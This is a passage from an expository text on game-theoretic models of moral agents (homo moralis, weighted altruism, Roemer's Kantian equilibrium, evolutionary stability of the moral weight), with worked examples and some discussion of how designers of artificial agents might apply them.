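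Randomising also matters when the dilemma repeats. If two *homo moralis* agents cannot randomise, they can credibly threaten permanent defection (grim trigger) up to κ = 1/3, and they cooperate without a threat from κ = 1/2, so grim trigger fails only between those values. For altruists, it fails between 1/4 and 2/3. The threat works if each round counts for at least (1 − 2κ)/(2 − 2κ) times as much as the one before. This minimum falls from 1/2 to 1/4 as κ rises from 0 to 1/3, so morality also makes the threat work for less patient agents. If the agents can randomise, however, the threat stops being credible at κ = 1/4, because an agent with a higher κ would rather cooperate sometimes than always defect.

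### Why the two objectives often look alike

In some games, an altruist and *Homo moralis* with equal weights (α = κ) make the same choices. Suppose cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other player b, whatever the other player does. An altruist cooperates if αb ≥ c, because it values the other's gain at αb. *Homo moralis* cooperates if κb ≥ c, because it gives weight κ to the case where both players cooperate and it receives b itself. The two conditions match whenever a player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own action and another that depends on the other's. The public goods game with a multiplied pot has this structure, so the weights calculated for altruists there also apply to *Homo moralis*.

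Payoffs usually do interact. A second contribution to a shared road, for instance, is often worth less than the first. Let each player contribute an amount at private cost C and let both enjoy a benefit B that depends on the total:

π(x, y) = B(x + y) − C(x)

An altruist that contributes slightly more gains B′(x + y) for itself, gives the other player the same amount, and pays C′(x), where the primes stand for the effect of a small increase. It stops when (1 + α)B′(x + y) = C′(x). *Homo moralis* has to allow for the imagined case in which both players contribute x. An increase in x then raises the total twice as fast, so it stops when

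(1 − κ)B′(x + y) + 2κB′(2x) = C′(x)

If both players contribute the same amount, x + y = 2x, and the left side becomes (1 + κ)B′(2x). The two conditions match when κ = α.

The result extends beyond public goods to any symmetric game with smoothly varying actions. Let π₁ be the effect on a player's payoff of a small increase in its own action, and π₂ the effect of a small increase in the other player's action. In a symmetric equilibrium where actions are not at the limits of their range, altruists satisfy π₁ + απ₂ = 0. For *homo moralis*, the condition is (1 − κ)π₁ + κ(π₁ + π₂) = 0, or π₁ + κπ₂ = 0. The conditions have the same form because an altruist weighs the effect of its action on the other player, while *homo moralis* weighs the effect that the same action by the other player would have on it, and these effects are equal when the players are in identical positions.

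Alger and Weibull use the example B = √(x + y) and C = x². With two players, each contributes 0.31 in equilibrium at weight 0, 0.41 at weight 1/2 and 0.50 at weight 1, and each principal's payoff rises from 0.69 to 0.74 and then 0.75. An observer who saw only these equilibria could not tell whether the agents were altruistic or moral.

An altruist and *Homo moralis* would respond differently to an unexpected move. If the other player contributes nothing, an altruist with α = 1/2 contributes 0.52, because its contribution is then worth more to both players. *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 contributes only 0.45, because part of its objective is still calculated as if both contribute. The first-order conditions also do not guarantee that the two agents have the same equilibria, because they only identify points where small changes don't help. At such a point, a large change may still help one agent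 and not the other.

A designer can use both weights at once. Salonia uses "universalisation" to mean asking what would happen if everyone acted equivalently. He treats this and concern for others as separate assumptions that one agent can satisfy together.

### When agents need to move together

Suppose two agents each choose High or Low. They earn 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Both would prefer to coordinate on High, but they have settled on Low, perhaps because High is a newer communication standard.

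An altruist stays at Low whatever its α. If it switches alone, both principals' payoffs fall from 1 to 0, so caring about the other only gives it a further reason to stay. *Homo moralis* assigns a value of 1 to staying and (1 − κ) × 0 + κ × 2 = 2κ to switching, so it switches if κ is above 1/2. Two agents with κ above 1/2 have only one equilibrium, at High. In general, Alger and Weibull find that agents can remain at the worse standard only if κ is no greater than the worse standard's payoff divided by the better one's.

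The same obstacle kept ten altruists at an overpriced facility in the cost-sharing example. *Homo moralis* leaves at any κ, because its share of the cost falls from 2 to at most 1 and its objective does not include the extra cost to those who remain.

An agent that is the only one to leave Low can reduce everyone's payoff, though. Suppose five agents play the High and Low game, and each earns 2 for every other agent that joins it at High or 1 for every other agent that joins it at Low. If four are selfish and one is *homo moralis* with κ above 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which only the moral one plays High. Its principal earns 0 and the other principals earn 3 each, whereas all five would earn 4 if it stayed at Low, as an altruist in its place would.

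The moral agent does better if others can follow. Alger and Weibull calculate what share of the others must be at High before an agent joins them. With these payoffs the share is (1 − 2κ)/(3(1 − κ)), which is a third for a selfish agent and zero at κ = 1/2. An altruist needs a third at any α. Suppose ten agents start at Low and respond in each round to what the others did in the previous one. One has κ = 0.6, three have κ = 0.45 and six are selfish. The agent with κ = 0.6 switches to High even though no one else has. The three with κ = 0.45 need only 6 per cent of the others at High, so they switch once they see one in nine there. The selfish agents then see four in nine at High and follow. Without the agent at κ = 0.6, the others would have stayed at Low.

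### When agents need to act differently

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same is less helpful when the players should do different things. Alger and Weibull discuss an example that the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein suggested. Two players each choose A or B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A earns 2 and the one who chose B earns 1. If both choose A, each earns some amount between 0 and 1 (here, 1/2). If both choose B, each earns nothing.

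*Homo kantiensis* chooses the probability x of playing A that would be best if both players used it. Its objective is x²/2 + 3x(1 − x), which is greatest at x = 3/5. Against someone who always plays A, its principal earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 on average, and the other player earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1. An altruist with α = 1 or a selfish agent would play B, which gives the principal 1 and the other player 2. Both players therefore earn less with *Homo kantiensis*, the most moral agent in the family, than with either of the other two agents.

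Two *homo kantiensis* agents also do poorly with each other. Each plays A with probability 3/5 and earns 0.9, for a total of 1.8, although the pair could have earned 3. Two altruists with no way to decide who plays A might do no better, since they have a mixed equilibrium with the same probabilities. But they can also settle on one playing A and the other B, which two *homo kantiensis* agents cannot do because a strategy of simply playing A or simply playing B makes both players do the same thing.

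Alger and Weibull's remedy is to assign roles by tossing a fair coin before play. One player gets role 1, the other gets role 2, and both see the result. A strategy is then a plan for both roles, such as "A in role 1 and B in role 2". If both players use that plan, they always choose differently, and each earns 1.5 on average. *Homo kantiensis* will choose this plan or its mirror image. The players still need a convention for choosing between the two plans, but the payoff from using the same strategy has risen from 0.9 to 1.5 without changing the agent's objective.

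### The departure from expected utility

In standard decision theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized, the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that follows this theory never strictly prefers tossing a coin between two actions to taking the better one, but *Homo moralis* can. In the running dilemma, with κ = 1/2 and an opponent that cooperates two times in three, it values always cooperating at 4.50, always defecting at 4.33 and cooperating two times in three at 4.56.

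The term π(x, x) contains the agent's own probability x twice, once for itself and once for its imagined copy, so the objective is quadratic in x. In a game with two actions, the coefficient of x² is κ times (payoff when both take the first action + payoff when both take the second − the two payoffs when they differ). In the running dilemma this is κ(5 + 3 − 7 − 2) = −κ, so the objective curves downwards, which favours randomising. In the High and Low game it is 3κ, so the objective curves upwards and an agent with any κ above 0 never wants to randomise. Two altruists in that game have an equilibrium in which each plays High with probability 1/3 and earns only 2/3, but two *homo moralis* agents have no such equilibrium.

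Much decision-making software scores each action and picks the highest. A *homo moralis* agent built this way will follow the thresholds for outright choices, 1/3 and 1/2, instead of 1/4 and 2/3. If the designer lets the agent choose probabilities, it has to act on whatever its random number generator returns. If it reconsidered after drawing "defect", it would rank cooperating with certainty above defecting, and would never carry out the defection it had planned.

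She also has to decide what it means for a copy to do the same. The formula assumes that the copy uses the same probabilities but makes its own draw. If the copy shared the agent's random numbers, both would always take the same action. The imagined payoff would then be 5x + 3(1 − x), which has no squared term, so the agent would have no preference for mixing.

Salonia identifies independence as the axiom that fails. Independence requires that an agent that prefers one option to another still prefers it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third option. He shows that the axiom holds only among actions that lead the agent to imagine the same response from the other player. On evolution, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* argues that once mixed equilibria are considered, any evolutionarily stable type must behave like an ordinary altruist.

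In his example of what can go wrong, two players each choose Left, Middle or Right. Each earns 1 if both choose Left, or if one chooses Middle and the other Right. Otherwise they earn nothing. *Homo kantiensis* always chooses Left, the only action that pays when both take it. If it expects the other player to choose Left or Middle with equal probability, Left gives it an even chance of earning 1 and Middle gives it nothing, so it seems to prefer the even chance. But if it expects Middle or Right with equal probability, Left gives it nothing and Middle gives it the even chance, and it still chooses Left. No ranking of payoffs, selfish or altruistic, can account for both choices, so anyone who infers this agent's values from the results it brings about will misread them.

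### Units, labels and roles

In a symmetric game, *homo moralis* does not have linear altruism's problem with units. Multiplying π by ten multiplies both parts of the objective by ten, and adding a constant to π adds the same constant to the objective, so neither change affects any choice. The other side's units do not matter, because the objective uses only the payoffs of the agent's own principal. The drawback is that the agent needs to know what counts as the same action.

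The payoff if everyone did the same can depend on how the actions are named. In Salonia's game, swapping the names of Middle and Right for one player leaves the payoffs from every pair of moves unchanged, but the players now succeed whenever they choose the same name, and the odd choices disappear. Naming also matters when two cars approach each other on an unmarked road. They pass safely if both keep right but collide if both keep to the north side, so an agent that thinks in compass directions will reject a rule that it would accept if it thought in terms of left and right. Salonia proposes that the agent instead imagine the others making an equal sacrifice. This gives the same results whatever the actions are called and also applies when players have different actions, but the designer must specify how to measure a sacrifice.

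The more common approach to asymmetric games uses the lottery over roles even when no lottery takes place. Suppose car A can give way to car B, which loses A one minute and saves B three. B has nothing to decide, so the question "What if B did the same?" has no answer. The agent in car A instead imagines that a fair coin decided, before the cars met, which would be A and which B, and it evaluates the plan "give way when I am A". Under this plan, the agent's principal loses one minute half the time. In the imagined case where the other side has the same plan, the principal also saves three minutes the other half of the time. The value of the plan is (−1 + 3κ)/2, so the agent gives way if κ is at least 1/3.

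That is exactly when an altruist with α = 1/3 would give way. The agent is again comparing payoffs between players, because it counts the three minutes saved for B's principal as if they were its own. If B reported its time in units a tenth as long, the saving would become 30 and the agent would give way at κ = 1/30.

People may not imagine such lotteries unprompted. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, in *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us*, hypothesise that people begin to feel this kind of moral concern when they realise that the roles might have been reversed. In their experiment, participants decide whether to sell a faulty good to a willing buyer, either before or after learning their role. An artificial agent does not account for a possible role reversal unless its designer writes the lottery into the objective.

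Laslier (2021), in *Universalization and altruism*, proves how closely the lottery ties the two objectives together. Let u₁ and u₂ be the payoffs in the two roles, and let a₁ and a₂ be the actions that a plan prescribes for them. When both players use the same plan, a player who considers changing only a₁ will choose it to maximise

u₁(a₁, a₂) + κu₂(a₁, a₂)

which is the altruistic objective with α = κ. Every equilibrium in which *homo moralis* agents share a plan is therefore also an equilibrium between altruists. The converse is false, because *homo moralis* can also consider changing its actions in both roles at once. In Laslier's example, a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, altruists can sustain mutual cooperation from α = 1/4, but *homo moralis* needs κ = 1/3. Mutual defection is an equilibrium for altruists up to α = 2/3, and for *homo moralis* only up to κ =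 1/2.

The lottery can change behaviour even in a symmetric game, which does not need one. In the running dilemma at κ = 1/2, both agents cooperating two times in three is no longer an equilibrium once the lottery is added, because an agent that switched to "cooperate in role 1, defect in role 2" would raise its objective from 4.56 to 4.67. The only remaining equilibria in which both agents follow the same plan are this one and its mirror image, under which one principal earns 2 and the other 7. Altruists behave as before, since Laslier shows that imagining the lottery does not change their objective. Roles raised the average payoff from 0.9 to 1.5 in Rubinstein's game, but here they lower it slightly, from 4.56 to 4.5, and make the outcome unequal.

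## Kantian equilibrium: a different test for a good move

Altruists and *homo moralis* agents have unusual objectives, but each still takes the other players' strategies as given and picks the strategy that its objective ranks highest. John Roemer's players care only about their own material payoffs, but they ask whether they would gain if everyone changed their actions in the same way.

Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, gives the example of two people who build a house together only because each needs somewhere to live. He doubts that fear of punishment explains much cooperation. Suppose selfish fishers who share a lake agree to limit their hours and to punish anyone who exceeds the limit. Punishing someone leaves the punisher worse off, so a fisher will do it only if somebody would punish her for failing to, and that person must face a similar threat. If the game has a last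 stage, nobody punishes in it. Nobody then has a reason to punish in the stage before, and the same reasoning rules out punishment in every earlier stage. Roemer thinks it simpler to suppose that most fishers fish for as long as they would like everyone else to.

### Same action, same factor, same amount

A simple Kantian equilibrium is an action that every player would most like all players to take. In a symmetric game the players agree on this action because each wants to maximize π(x, x). *Homo moralis* with κ = 1 makes the same choice, so in the running dilemma both agents always cooperate. But a Kantian equilibrium does not always involve full cooperation. If the temptation payoff is 9, π(x, x) becomes 3 + 5x − 3x², which is greatest at x = 5/6. Each agent then defects one time in six, and each principal earns 5.08 on average instead of the 5 from full cooperation.

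Players with different costs or abilities usually disagree about which single action all of them should take. Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, therefore has them compare changes from a given profile of contributions. The profile is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no player would like everyone to multiply their contributions by the same factor. For example, a fisher fishes 10 per cent longer only if she would like all the fishers to fish 10 per cent longer.

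In an additive Kantian equilibrium, no player would like everyone to raise or lower their contributions by the same amount. A hunter takes a two-hour nap only if he would like the whole party to take one. A simple Kantian equilibrium of a symmetric game passes both the multiplicative and the additive test.

### Why the outcome is efficient

Roemer's efficiency results apply to monotone games, in which a player who does more always helps the others, as when contributing to a public good, or always harms them, as when fishing on a shared lake.

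To see why a simple Kantian equilibrium x* is efficient when actions help, suppose that some other pair of actions made one player better off and neither worse off. The two actions must differ, because x* is the best action for both to share. Raising the smaller action to match the larger helps the player who was already doing more, and who was at least as well off as at x*. Both players now take the same action, and she is strictly better off than at x*, which contradicts the definition of x*.

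A similar argument works for a multiplicative equilibrium in which everyone contributes something. Suppose another profile were better for somebody and worse for nobody, and let r be the largest factor by which any player's contribution grows in moving to it. If everyone multiplied their contributions by r instead, the player with that factor would contribute the same as in the new profile, and the others would contribute at least as much. If any of the others would contribute more, the player with factor r would be better off than in the new profile, and so better off than in the original. If all the factors are equal, multiplying by r produces the new profile, which somebody prefers to the original. In either case someone would want everyone to multiply by r, so the original profile is not an equilibrium. The additive version uses the largest increase instead of the largest factor.

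A profile in which nobody contributes always passes the multiplicative test, however bad it is, because multiplying zero by any factor changes nothing. It fails the additive test if anyone would prefer everybody to contribute a little.

The results do not extend to non-monotone games such as Rubinstein's, where players do best by acting differently. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2019), in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation*, conclude that the simple version works well in monotone games but not when efficient cooperation requires people to do different tasks.

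### A public good with unequal costs

Suppose two agents contribute x₁ and x₂ to a public good. Each principal benefits from the total and pays for its own agent's contribution:

payoff to player i = x₁ + x₂ − cᵢxᵢ²/2

Let c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 9, so that a contribution of a given size costs the second player nine times as much.

A selfish agent contributes until a small increase costs as much as it brings in, which happens when cᵢxᵢ = 1. The Nash equilibrium is therefore (1, 1/9), and the principals earn 0.61 and 1.06. The second principal earns more because it benefits from the first player's large contribution and bears the cost of only a small one.

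If both agents multiply their contributions by λ, player i gets λ(x₁ + x₂) − λ²cᵢxᵢ²/2. This is greatest at λ = 1 when

x₁ + x₂ = cᵢxᵢ²

The left side is the same for both players, so x₁² = 9x₂² and x₁ = 3x₂. Substituting gives 4x₂ = 9x₂², so the multiplicative equilibrium is (4/3, 4/9). Each principal earns 8/9, or about 0.89.

This outcome is efficient, but the second player does worse than under Nash play. Each player gains 0.67 from the rise in total contributions. The first player's cost rises by 0.39, but the second player's contribution quadruples, which raises its cost by 0.83.

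Under the additive test, the first player loses instead. If both agents add a small amount to their contributions, each principal's benefit rises twice as fast as its own agent's contribution, so the condition is cᵢxᵢ = 2. The equilibrium is (2, 2/9), where the principals earn 0.22 and 2.00. These contributions also maximise the total payoff, so two altruists with α = 1 would choose them.

Roemer links the choice of test to how a community shares what it produces. The multiplicative test makes a fishing economy efficient when each fisher keeps her own catch, while the additive test makes a hunting economy efficient when hunters divide their catch equally. He sees no ethically interesting connection between a sharing rule and the test that suits it, and supposes that communities found the right test through random cultural evolution. In the public-good game, both tests produce efficient outcomes,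 so efficiency is no reason to prefer either.

### Requiring that everyone gain

Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, objects that cooperation should benefit everyone who takes part. In his example, two people with incomes of 1 and 3 contribute to a public good, and each one's payoff is the total contribution times the income she keeps. In the Nash equilibrium, the poorer person contributes nothing and the richer contributes 1.5, so their payoffs are 1.5 and 2.25. In the multiplicative equilibrium, each contributes half her income. The richer person's payoff rises to 3, but the poorer person's falls to 1.

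Grillo's alternative treats two strategies as the same if, when played together, they give both players the same gain over their Nash payoffs. Each agent asks which strategy it would choose if the other chose one that made their gains equal. Both then want that equal gain to be as large as possible, so they can agree on a pair of strategies. Grillo proves that the outcome is efficient under mild conditions on the set of feasible payoffs. In the game with costs 1 and 9, the agents contribute about 1.44 and 0.36. Their principals earn 0.77 and 1.21, a gain of about 0.15 each.

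However, gains can be called equal only if they are measured in a common unit. If the second principal multiplied its reported payoffs by ten, equal reported gains would be real gains of about 0.02 for it and 0.21 for the first principal. A principal therefore has a reason to understate its payoffs, whereas a principal facing an altruist has a reason to exaggerate them.

Grillo also offers a version that does not compare payoffs between players. The agents first agree on a target, which can be any efficient profile both prefer to Nash play. They then treat strategies as alike if those strategies give each player the same fraction of the gain it would get at the target. Both will want to reach the target in full. Since this is true of every such target, the agents need some other reason for choosing one.

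### Changing the scale

The designer has a similar freedom with the multiplicative test, because she can choose where to start counting contributions. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that in monotone games with concave payoffs, any efficient profile in which everyone contributes is a multiplicative equilibrium for some starting point. The designer sets a minimum contribution for one or more players and applies the test to what they contribute above it.

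The proof uses a plot with x₁ on one axis and x₂ on the other. Multiplying both contributions by the same factor moves the profile along a straight line through the origin. An indifference curve joins profiles that give a player the same payoff, and at an efficient profile the two players' curves touch and share a tangent. If this tangent passes through the origin, scaling moves the profile along it, so a small change gains neither player anything. With concave payoffs, a large change doesn't either, so the profile passes the test. If the tangent misses the origin, the designer can move the origin to a point on the tangent.

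In the game with costs 1 and 9, a floor of 0.62 for the first player makes Grillo's profile a multiplicative equilibrium, and a floor of 1.78 does the same for the profile from the additive test.

| Profile | Contributions | Payoffs | Floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.00, 0.11 | 0.61, 1.06 | – |
| Multiplicative equilibrium | 1.33, 0.44 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0, 0 |
| Grillo's equal gains | 1.44, 0.36 | 0.77, 1.21 | 0.62, 0 |
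| Multiplicative, counted from Nash | 1.48, 0.34 | 0.73, 1.30 | 1, 0.11 |
| Additive equilibrium | 2.00, 0.22 | 0.22, 2.00 | 1.78, 0 |

If each player's floor is its Nash contribution, both players gain over Nash play. This holds in general because the multiplicative test also considers a factor of zero, which would return everyone to the floor, so a profile that left someone worse off than at the floor would fail. Measuring contributions from the Nash level therefore answers Grillo's objection without comparing payoffs between players. It can also protect Kantian agents from selfish opponents, as Sloev and Lianos show in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026).

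The designer must also decide what to multiply. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) considers two countries that reduce pollution at different costs. Under Nash play, the lower-cost country earns 1.50 and the other earns 1.80. They earn 2.19 and 1.83 if they apply the test to the quantity of pollution they remove, and 2.03 each if they apply it to the money they spend. Both countries gain either way, but the lower-cost country prefers to use quantities and the other prefers money. The choice makes no difference in the public-good game above, because costs there rise with the square of the contribution. Multiplying both contributions by λ therefore multiplies both players' spending by λ².

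Players who choose their own scales can exploit that freedom. *Moral Geometry* (2026) concludes that the Kantian imperative then becomes a flexible strategic tool.

The multiplicative test can therefore select an outcome on principle only after someone has fixed the scale and the starting point. Those choices determine how the players share the gains from cooperation, which is where their interests conflict. Sloev and Lianos see this as an advantage, because a society can set the floors to suit its view of fairness. They suggest that people often find it easier to agree on minimum standards than on final shares, but they do not model how the players would reach agreement.

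Roemer's claim to a principled answer is strongest in symmetric games, because when identical players share the same scale and floor, the condition for an equal outcome is the same whatever the scale.

### Is the test rational, and is it Kant's?

Philosophers and economists debated these questions in a symposium on Roemer's book *How We Cooperate* (2019), published in the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics* (volume 13, issue 2, 2020). The symposium includes papers by Itai Sher, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, Peter Vallentyne, and Jean-François Laslier, followed by Roemer's response (Erasmus University Rotterdam, *New issue EJPE now available*).

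In *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020), Sher objects to Kantian equilibrium's dependence on scale. As Sloev and Lianos summarise the objection, relabelling strategies without changing any payoffs can alter the Kantian equilibria but not the Nash equilibria. Preferences alone therefore do not determine what a Kantian player should do, and the theory also needs a morally privileged way of measuring strategies.

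Roemer accepts that the result depends on how the strategies are described, but he sees this as more than a defect. In his view, players who cooperate have to recognise what makes their situations alike, so the description of their strategies is part of the theory's moral content. This reply works well for identical fishers who measure their fishing in hours. It helps less with the two countries, because quantity and spending are both natural measures and each favours a different country.

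The debate also concerned whether a selfish player could rationally follow the test or would need non-material motives. Sloev and Lianos cite Sher, Braham and van Hees, and Roemer on this question. In his 2015 survey, Roemer argued that rationality has a clear meaning when one person decides alone but a less clear one in a game. He asked why cooperation should be irrational if it makes everyone better off. He recognised the standard answer, that each player would do better still by defecting while the others cooperate. He replied that evolution may have equipped people to reason in the Kantian way, and that it would not be useful to call such reasoning irrational. He also thought that most people reason this way only when they trust many others to do the same.

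Trust does not remove the difficulty. An agent in the running dilemma that trusts the other to cooperate no longer fears earning 2, but it could still earn 7 by defecting instead of 5 by cooperating. If it cares only about its own payoff and its choice does not affect what the other does, it has no reason to cooperate. Roemer allows that his test may embody a sense of fairness. In his *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (2020), he acknowledges that he was ambiguous about Kantian optimisation and that his commentators made him rethink several of his claims.

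Roemer finds some support for his theory in a trust game that Cox, Ostrom and colleagues ran with students in 2009. The first player can send any part of a sum to the second, who receives a multiple of that amount and can return some of it. A risk-averse Kantian choosing a plan for both roles would send everything as first player and return half of the pair's combined wealth as second player. Three of the 34 pairs did this, and 11 first players sent everything. In four pairs, both players behaved selfishly. These results fit Roemer's theory, but a first player might also send everything out of altruism.

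The name "Kantian" is also open to question. Braham and van Hees called their paper *Kantian Kantian Optimization*. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* calls the connection to Kant's own ideas "quite loose". It notes that Roemer recognises this, and it offers rule utilitarianism as another interpretation. Grillo similarly considers the economic approach closer to rule-consequentialism, which judges a rule by what would happen if everyone followed it.

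Kant held that an action has no moral worth if it accords with duty but is done out of self-interest, as when a shopkeeper charges fair prices because that is good for business. Roemer's fisher limits her hours because she would be better off if everyone did. Her reason resembles the shopkeeper's, so citing Kant does little to support the outcome she reaches.

### What a designer would have to build

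A designer who adopts Roemer's approach can keep the principal's payoff as the agent's objective but has to change how the agent compares actions. In the public-good game, each agent could observe the other's contribution and then choose its own so that multiplying both contributions by the same factor would not increase its principal's payoff. The first agent would solve x₁² = x₁ + x₂, and the second would solve 9x₂² = x₁ + x₂.

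Suppose the two agents start from the Nash contributions and take turns. The first agent raises its contribution from 1 to 1.10, and the second raises its from 0.11 to 0.41. On their next turns they move to 1.31 and 0.44, close to the Kantian equilibrium of 4/3 and 4/9. Neither agent needs to know the other's costs, but both must use the same scale and starting point.

An ordinary learning agent repeats whatever raises its own reward. If that reward were its principal's payoff, the agent would not stay at this equilibrium. With the other agent's contribution unchanged, the first agent could raise its principal's payoff from 0.89 to 0.94 by going back to a contribution of 1, and the second could raise its principal's payoff from 0.89 to 1.39 by going back to 1/9.

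The designer could try to reproduce the outcome with altruistic rewards instead. An altruist in this game contributes until cᵢxᵢ = 1 + α, so the first agent would need α = 1/3 and the second would need α = 3, which means valuing the other principal's payoff three times as much as its own principal's. To find these weights, the designer would first have to calculate the Kantian equilibrium, then recalculate it whenever the ratio between the costs changed.

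*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* finds that Kantian equilibria are computationally intractable in games with finite lists of actions, and that failing to coordinate on one can greatly reduce the players' payoffs. For example, two equally good communication standards both pass the simple test, but agents that choose different ones cannot communicate. The paper suggests that a proper extension to general games will probably involve program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. An agent could then check whether the others follow the same procedure before relying on them to do so.

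## Setting the weight by evolutionary stability

Weighted altruism and *homo moralis* both need a weight between 0 and 1. The weight that sustains cooperation differs from game to game, so a designer who cannot foresee her agent's games cannot calculate it. Alger and Weibull derive a weight that depends on who meets whom and is the same for every game. Their theorem is about people whose preferences spread when they bring high payoffs, but the mathematics applies equally to programs that firms copy when those programs earn high payoffs.

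### The model and the theorem

Members of a large population meet in pairs and play a symmetric game. Each member's type is a utility function, which can take almost any form. A type may be selfish, altruistic, spiteful or committed to a single strategy. Players know their own type but not their partner's, though they know how likely they are to meet each type. They play a Nash equilibrium given those beliefs. Each type then multiplies according to the material payoffs its members earn.

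Suppose nearly everyone is of one type, the residents, while a small share ε are mutants of another type. As ε shrinks towards zero, a resident almost always meets another resident, but a mutant may still meet other mutants quite often, for instance because they live near one another. In this limit, the index of assortativity, σ, is the chance that a mutant meets another mutant. It is 0 if everyone meets at random and 1 if individuals meet only their own type.

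Alger and Weibull prove that *homo moralis* with κ = σ is evolutionarily stable against every type that would behave differently as a rare mutant. This requires that *homo moralis* have a unique best reply to its own equilibrium strategy. They also prove a converse. If a resident type has only one equilibrium strategy, and *homo moralis* with κ = σ would not play it in equilibrium, some mutant can invade. The converse assumes that any strategy could have a mutant committed to it. This is easy to grant for software, because anyone can write a program that always plays a given strategy.

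To see why the theorem holds, let the residents play x*. A rare mutant that plays y meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so it earns on average

(1 − σ)π(y, x*) + σπ(y, y)

This is the objective of *homo moralis* with κ = σ. The residents have that objective, and x* is the strategy that maximises it against x*. Any other y therefore earns the mutants less than the residents' π(x*, x*). Payoffs change continuously with ε, so the residents still earn more as long as the mutants are few. If the residents play a strategy that does not maximise this expression, some other strategy earns more, and mutants committed to it will spread.

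The question "what if the other player did the same?" is hypothetical for a resident, but in a fraction σ of a rare mutant's meetings, the other player really does do the same.

### The theorem in the running dilemma

When σ = 1/2, the stable type is *homo moralis* with κ = 1/2, which cooperates two times in three against its own kind and earns 4.56. A rare mutant that always defects earns 3 + 4 × 2/3 = 5.67 against a resident but only 3 against another mutant, an average of 4.33. One that always cooperates earns 4 against a resident and 5 against another mutant, an average of 4.50. In general, a mutant that cooperates with probability y earns

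4.56 − (y − 2/3)²/2

so every departure from the residents' behaviour costs it something, in either direction.

Other populations can be invaded at this σ. If the residents are selfish, they earn 3, and mutants that always cooperate earn (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5. If the residents always cooperate, they earn 5. Mutants that always defect also average 5, but mutants that cooperate half the time average 5.125 and can spread.

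Alger and Weibull also apply the theorem to the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price used in 1973 to introduce the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy. Suppose two agents contest a resource worth 2. If only one fights, it takes the resource. If neither fights, each gets 1 on average. If both fight, the damage leaves each with −1. The stable probability of fighting is (1 − σ)/(2(1 + σ)).

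| σ | Dilemma: chance of cooperating | Dilemma: payoff | Contest: chance of fighting | Contest: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 4.56 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A little assortativity reduces fighting in the contest straight away, but it changes nothing in the dilemma until σ passes 1/4.

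### Calculating σ for siblings and schoolmates

Suppose each child takes its preferences from one parent, chosen with equal probability and independently of its siblings. A child with a very rare preference almost certainly has just one parent who holds it. A full sibling copies that parent with probability 1/2, so σ = 1/2, the weight in Bergstrom's rule for siblings. If the children share only one parent, the rare preference came from the shared parent with probability 1/2, and the half-sibling copies that parent with probability 1/2, so σ = 1/4. In the running dilemma, the stable type at σ = 1/4 always defects, so half-siblings should treat each other no better than strangers do.

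Inheritance can also be cultural. In their 2012 working paper, Alger and Weibull suppose that each child copies a parent with some probability ρ and otherwise copies a random adult. Two full siblings share a source only if both copy the same parent, so σ falls to ρ²/2, or 0.32 when ρ = 0.8.

Their example of business partners comes closest to the case of artificial agents. Each school teaches its students one set of business values. A new graduate partners with a former schoolmate with probability p, and otherwise with a random graduate from any school. If one of very many schools changes the values it teaches, each of its graduates has probability p of getting a partner who holds the new values, so σ = p.

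In the published version, only some students absorb the new teaching. If an average of μ students in a class of n change their values, then (μ − 1)/(n − 1) of a changed student's classmates have also changed. If 40 of 100 students change and the probability of choosing a classmate is 1/2, σ is 39/99 × 1/2, or about 0.2.

### Agents that meet copies of their own model

Models can take the place of schools in this argument. Suppose all agents built on the same model have the same objective, and each agent meets a copy of its own model with probability p and otherwise a random agent from the whole market. A new objective that arrives with a new model then has σ = p, and the theorem gives κ = p. If p = 1/2, the stable agent cooperates two-thirds of the time in the running dilemma.

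This p must be the chance that remains when the model is rare, so a large market share does not raise it. Suppose agents meet at random and one model has 40 per cent of the market. Its agents meet copies 40 per cent of the time, but agents of every other model also meet them 40 per cent of the time, so σ is 0 and, by the theorem, selfishness is favoured. The developer would need some reason why its agents meet each other more often than they would at random, such as customers in one industry all buying the same product.

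A partial trial can make a cooperative objective look like a failure even when a full rollout would succeed. Suppose a developer has 100 deployed agents that meet each other half the time, and it gives the new objective to 40 of them. By the calculation for the class of 100, σ is about 0.2, so the stable agent defects in the running dilemma. If the developer gives the objective to all 100, σ is 1/2 and the stable agent mostly cooperates.

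So far the agents cannot tell copies from strangers. Alger and Weibull show that when players can recognise each other's group but not their preferences, the stable degree of morality depends on the group. It is 0 towards outsiders, because a mutant never meets another mutant among them, and 1 within a group whose members all change together. In the running dilemma with p = 1/2, agents that recognise their own model earn 5 with copies and 3 with others, an average of 4. Agents that cannot recognise it earn 4.56 with everyone. Recognition lowers payoffs here because it removes the uncertainty that made agents cooperate with strangers. At p = 0.2, recognition raises payoffs from 3 to 3.4, because without it nobody would cooperate.

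### How a selfish agent can arrive at the same formula

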